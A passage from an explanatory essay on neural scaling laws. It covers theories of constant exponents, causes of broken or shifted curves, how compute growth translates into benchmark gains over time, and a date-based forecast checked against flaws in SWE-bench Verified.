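for every value of C. Compare an exponential, e^(−C/C₀). When C is far below C₀, a tenfold increase changes almost nothing, and when C is near C₀, it removes nearly all of the loss. The constant C₀ marks a special size, and a power law has none. So if models improve through a process that works in the same way at every size, the exponent should stay constant. Researchers have proposed several such processes.

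Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. They suppose that everything relevant to a prediction varies along d independent directions, and that a network divides this d-dimensional space into regions and makes a simple approximation in each. The exponent follows in four steps:

1. Divide a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into small cubes with sides of length s. This makes N = s^(−d) small cubes, each of which needs its own parameters.
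2. Fit a straight slope within each small cube. The error is then proportional to s².
3. The reducible loss is proportional to the square of the error, or s⁴.
4. Since s = N^(−1/d), the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

The parameter exponent should therefore be about 4/d, or larger if the data have some simple structure that the network can exploit.

On this theory, the line also stays straight for so long because the models' resolution hardly changes. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions, and halving the side of every cube in 53 dimensions takes 2⁵³ times as many parameters, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Kaplan's largest model had about two million times as many parameters as the smallest, which would shrink the sides by only about a quarter.

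Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea on small networks that learned to imitate other networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, and the measured dimension closely matched 4/α, where α is the parameter exponent. For language models, they measured at least 90 dimensions, whereas 4/α was 53. That is consistent with the exponent being larger than 4/d but, in their words, "quite far from equality". The mismatch grows if we use an exponent for the reducible loss, as the theory strictly requires, because Hoffmann's 0.34 corresponds to only about 12 dimensions.

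*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. With D training examples spread over d dimensions, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also inversely proportional to d. They found that switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs had a strong effect on the exponent, while merging image categories into broader ones had no effect. As with the language models, the link between exponent and dimension was less clear for standard image datasets than for artificial ones.

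### Skills of unequal frequency

A second theory starts from what a model has to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. Some are useful in almost every sentence and others hardly ever. Models learn the most useful first. If the k-th item on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n items still lacks a share equal to the sum of all the rest, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). Its loss is then

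L = floor + constant × n^(−α)

If every item takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the parameter exponent is α. With α at 0.076, the thousandth item is useful about one-twelfth as often as the hundredth. Each tenfold increase in parameters makes room for ten times as many items, but the added items are useful so much less often that loss falls by the same percentage each time.

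To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task rather suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is weaker. The team grouped 10,000 of a small Pythia model's predictions by the parameters involved and ranked the groups by size. The theory predicted a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The loss on most individual tokens improved gradually over several model sizes instead of dropping once, so if the theory is right, most tokens must depend on several quanta. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in these discrete pieces.

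If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each item, the theory also predicts a data exponent of α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. For Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076, the predicted data exponent is 0.071, but Kaplan measured 0.095. This is larger than his parameter exponent, so the theory can't be the whole explanation for his results. For Hoffmann's parameter exponent of 0.34, the prediction is 0.25, which is proportionally closer to the 0.28 he measured.

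The theories also differ on what would end the straight line:

- For Sharma and Kaplan, the line ends when the model runs out of data or reaches the entropy of the text. It could also bend if further progress required the model to resolve new directions in which the data vary only slightly. The dimension would then be higher and the exponent smaller.
- For Michaud and colleagues, the line continues as long as there are rarer skills to learn and their frequencies follow the same power law. If useful skills became scarcer than that law implies, the loss would approach its floor sooner.

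The second theory implies much the same about benchmarks as Truong's question difficulties do. Scores should rise gradually if the skills a benchmark tests are spread along the list, and jump if they are close together.

Researchers do not agree on what causes scaling laws. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct explanations and calls the causes poorly understood. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a broader model in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, and Michaud's model appears to be a limiting case of it. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still found it unclear how such theories apply to large language models. These theories give a forecaster some reason to expect a constant exponent while the data and training method stay the same, but none reliably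 predicts where the line will end.

### What bends the line

The irreducible loss bends a line in total loss even when nothing else changes. The other causes can bend a line in either total or reducible loss.

The simplest is to hold one input fixed. The Chinchilla formula shows what happens if a developer starts from Chinchilla itself and increases compute in three different ways. The table gives the reducible loss in nats, using Hoffmann's unrounded constants:

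| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters and text grow equally | Only text grows | Only parameters grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 10 times | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| 100 times | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 times | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.150 |

When parameters and text both grow, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. When only text grows, the first tenfold increase also removes about 30%, but the next two remove 22% and 15%. A forecaster who saw only the first step would have no reason to suspect a problem. When only parameters grow, the three steps remove 20%, 12% and 6%.

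Bahri and colleagues describe what happens when one input grows without limit and the other stays fixed. The loss approaches a limiting value, and in many cases the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the growing input. The exponent in those cases is 1, much larger than 0.076, but it describes how quickly the loss approaches this limit. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that, in simpler linear models, one input is always the bottleneck and only the bottleneck's exponent depends on the details of the data.

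The last column of the table also shows roughly what happens when text is scarce. Developers can train on the same text several times, but models learn less from repeated tokens than from new ones, and large models start to memorise them. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times over. When they enlarged the model without changing other settings, it eventually overfitted and its loss rose. Adjusting weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, at every size brought the loss down to 3.40. They reached the same loss with 2.2 times less compute by running the model's middle layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters. So the point where scarce data bends the line depends partly on how well developers use the data they have.

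Brandfonbrener's experiments showed that changing the training mixture can alter both the height and the slope of the line. If a developer adds much more code halfway through a series of models, a single line fitted to all of them mixes two trends. In Michaud's terms, the new mixture reorders the list of skills, so scores on a programming benchmark could jump with no change in compute.

Developers can also find new ways to use compute, as they did when they began using large amounts of it for reinforcement learning. Ord allows that long-run progress could be a series of S-curves, with each new method taking over as the last one levels off. The combined trend might look straight for years, but extrapolating it would mean assuming that someone will find the next method in time.

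### Broken scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that follow one power law for a while and then change to another. With a single break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is the loss or error and x is the input. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height, and c₀ is the exponent before the break at d₁. The large bracket is close to 1 when x is far below d₁, but contributes a factor of (x/d₁)^(−c₁) when x is far above it, so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f₁ sets how gradual the change is, with smaller values giving a sharper break. Each additional break multiplies in another bracket with three new constants.

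Most of these constants have no effect until the break is near. Suppose the exponent falls from 0.050 to 0.020 at the break, and a is 0. The table shows how far the loss is above the old straight line.

| Input relative to the break | Sharp break (f₁ = 0.25) | Gradual break (f₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00008% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 15% | 15% |

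At half the input needed to reach the sharp break, the loss is 0.05% too high, or 0.001 nats on a loss of 2. Ordinary variation between training runs would easily hide that. A gradual break gives more warning, but a straight line with a slightly lower exponent would account for part of the difference, and the forecaster would probably mistake that line for the true trend.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit with networks that learned to add four-digit numbers, where the break came at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included some networks trained on at least 720 examples. A forecaster who has only points from before the break cannot tell from the formula that it is coming.

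The formula did very well when there were points on both sides of a break. On a published set of scaling results, it gave the most accurate extrapolation of five formulas on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image tasks, while none of the other four was most accurate on more than 14% of either. However, a curve with enough breaks can fit any smooth data, so a close fit to existing models proves little, as Krajewski's comparison with a simple power law showed.

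### Shifting the line and changing its slope

If the reducible loss is R = A × C^(−γ), where C is compute, better training methods can change the line in two ways. A method that lowers A moves the whole line down and saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. A method that raises γ makes the line steeper, so the fraction saved grows with scale.

Most improvements seem to be of the first kind. Hestness and colleagues found this for network designs in 2017, and Chen and colleagues say it is still the conventional view. They cite Muon, a newer training algorithm that other researchers credit with a 40% gain in compute efficiency at every scale tested. Ord uses the same distinction to argue that better algorithms haven't overcome the diminishing returns to scaling, because although they cut the compute required by a constant factor each year, the next gain in quality still requires multiplying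 compute by as much as before.

Chen and colleagues looked for exceptions. In their main method, the network becomes deeper during training. The middle part of the network runs twice for at least the first half of training. The team then copies it so that it runs four times, and training continues with the copies free to change independently. They tuned each design separately, trained a series of models from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and asked how much more compute a standard transformer would need to reach the same loss.

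| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute advantage over a standard transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.6 times | End of the measured series |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 times | Fitted lines, plus one test run of the new design |
| 10²⁵ | 2.7 times | Projection |

The test run used eight times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. This is good evidence that the line for the new design holds a little beyond the models in the fit. The 2.7 figure is much less certain because it extends both lines by another four orders of magnitude. It also uses one irreducible loss for both designs, fitted only to the standard models, and an error in that value would change the fitted exponents.

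Tuning can also imitate or hide a change in slope. When Chen and colleagues trained another of their designs with settings chosen for the standard transformer, its improvement in slope disappeared. Researchers disagree even about older comparisons. Chen and colleagues cite Kaplan's study as showing that transformers have a better exponent than LSTMs, an earlier design, while Sharma and Kaplan cite it as showing that the two scale similarly.

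If the projection is right, the effect on a benchmark forecast is modest. The projected advantage grows from 1.6 to 2.7 over five orders of magnitude, or about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, which raises the slope of the 9.4-point line to about 9.8 points. The constant part of the advantage matters about as much as the growth. Having 1.6 times the compute adds 1.9 points from the start, and the steeper slope adds another 2.1 points by 10²⁵ FLOP.

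### From compute to calendar time

A forecast in compute has no dates in it. To add them, multiply the gain per tenfold increase by the number of tenfold increases per year. If compute grows by a factor g each year,

points per year = 9.4 × log₁₀ g

With fivefold annual growth, the gain along the line is 9.4 × 0.70, or 6.6 points a year, and a 20-point gain would take about three years. With twofold annual growth, the gain is 2.8 points a year, and the same 20 points would take about seven years.

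Better methods add to this. Ord quotes estimates from Epoch AI that training compute has grown about 4 times a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. A constant shift repeated every year has the same effect as faster growth in compute:

| Growth in compute per year | Points per year from compute alone | Points per year with algorithms improving 3 times a year |
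|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 4 times | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| 2 times | 2.8 | 7.3 |

When compute growth drops from 5x to 2x a year, progress falls by more than half in the middle column but only by about a third in the last. The last column assumes algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which might not hold if researchers had less compute for experiments.

Scores rise in a straight line over time only if the growth rate stays constant. If compute grew by factors of 5, 4, 3 and 2 in successive years, the annual gains from compute would be 6.6, 5.7, 4.5 and 2.8 points. Someone watching the yearly scores would see progress slowing, even though every tenfold increase in compute still added 9.4 points. In February 2026, Ord expected roughly this pattern, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws for pretraining will continue to hold, but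 thinks that exponential growth in inputs can't last.

Training text is one of the inputs that must grow with compute. On the Chinchilla path, data grows roughly as the square root of compute, so using 5 times as much compute each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, or about 56 times as much after five years.

### A forecast by date

Some forecasters plot performance against release date instead of compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) did this because developers no longer published the training compute of most leading models. The paper first fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings by release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The paper then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score.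 The straight line assumes that growth in compute and improvements in method together raise the rating by the same amount each year.

They tested six methods by hiding later models and predicting their scores on six benchmarks. The method that used date and Elo had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Predicting directly from the logarithm of compute gave 11.9, and going from compute to Elo to score gave 19.7. The best method, at 8.2, went from date to a combined measure of other benchmark scores, much like Ruan's. These errors include only the best models at each date, so the ranking is based on few data points.

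In early 2025, the team used the Elo route to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, for January 2026. They predicted 54% for models in a simple setup and 87% for models in the best publicly known setups. The setup is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and may let it try several times. In the data they started from, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one.

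The January 2026 leaderboard is a poor test of the 54% forecast, because public entries use tuned setups. A fair test would run the team's own simple setup on the newer models. The problem with the 87% forecast is the benchmark itself. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

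Those 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones make up at least 16% of it. If no model could pass them by writing a correct solution, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling of their S-shaped curve at 100%. Models that remembered a published solution could still pass a faulty test, which would raise their scores above what their ability justified. Faulty tests lower scores and remembered solutions raise them, both by unknown amounts, so a result a few points above or below 87% would be weak evidence of whether returns had been steady.
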